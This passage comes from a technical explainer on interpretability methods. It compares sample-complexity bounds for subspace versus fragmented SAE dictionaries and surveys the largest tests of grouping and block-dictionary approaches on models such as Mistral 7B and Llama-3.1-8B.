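For the same circle in Mistral's 4,096-dimensional activations, this formula gives about 615,000 samples, far more than 86. That number is sufficient but very conservative, because the theorem assumes noiseless samples, and any two noiseless points that are not on the same line through the origin determine the circle's plane exactly.

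The formulas are more informative about how the number of samples grows as the permitted error shrinks. When the error is ten times smaller, the subspace formula requires 100 times as many samples in any dimension. Under the covering theorem, the fragmented dictionary needs slightly more than 10 times as many for a circle, over 1,000 times as many for a feature with four embedding dimensions, and over 10 million times as many for one with eight. The bounds therefore clearly favour subspaces for features with about four or more embedding dimensions, but not for the calendar circles.

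Several idealisations limit what this says about real training:

- Each sample contains one feature and nothing else. Real activations mix many concepts, and separating them is most of what a dictionary has to learn.
- The feature's points are spread evenly over a whole sphere. A thin curve such as a helix needs far fewer directions to cover.
- Only one direction is active at a time. On synthetic data, SAEs with enough active latents used only about two per dimension.
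- The fragmented dictionary already exists. One example per direction shows that the direction is in use, but learning it would probably take more.

For a concept like the months, the extra data hardly matters. Even a concept that appears on one token in 100,000 has 5,000 examples in 500 million tokens, far more than 86. Fragmentation could matter for concepts that are much rarer or have many dimensions. The matched GPT-2 comparison does not test this, because SASA and the SAEs trained on the same 300 million tokens.

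### The largest tests so far

The two approaches have reached models of similar size.

| Approach | Largest model | Largest dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering decoder directions | Mistral 7B | 65,536 latents, on Mistral 7B |
| Ising grouping | Llama-3.1-8B | 32,768 latents, on Llama-3.1-8B |
| Block dictionaries | Mistral 7B | 131,072 directions, on DINOv3 |

The Mistral block dictionary had 32,768 directions. The largest DINOv3 dictionaries had four times as many, but the DINOv3 version tested is a much smaller model whose activations have only 768 entries. Shafran and colleagues worked with Llama-3.1-8B, but the mixture of factor analysers they trained is not an additive dictionary.

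Researchers could use the open SAE for Llama 3.3 70B to test grouping without training a dictionary, on a model almost nine times as large as any in the table. A block dictionary for that model would need a full training run, but grouped latents from the open SAE might be a good starting point for the blocks. The starting point could matter because each direction stays in its assigned block, and training does not easily move a feature from one block to another.

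No published comparison appears to match total compute between grouping and block training. Dalili and Mahdavi come closest on a real model. They train matched GPT-2 dictionaries, each on one A100, but compare SASA only with ungrouped SAEs. A full comparison would have to count the compute used for the forward passes, every dictionary trained while choosing settings, and the pairwise analysis. It would also have to report results separately for teams that can start from a released SAE, since most of the computation for grouping has already been done for them.
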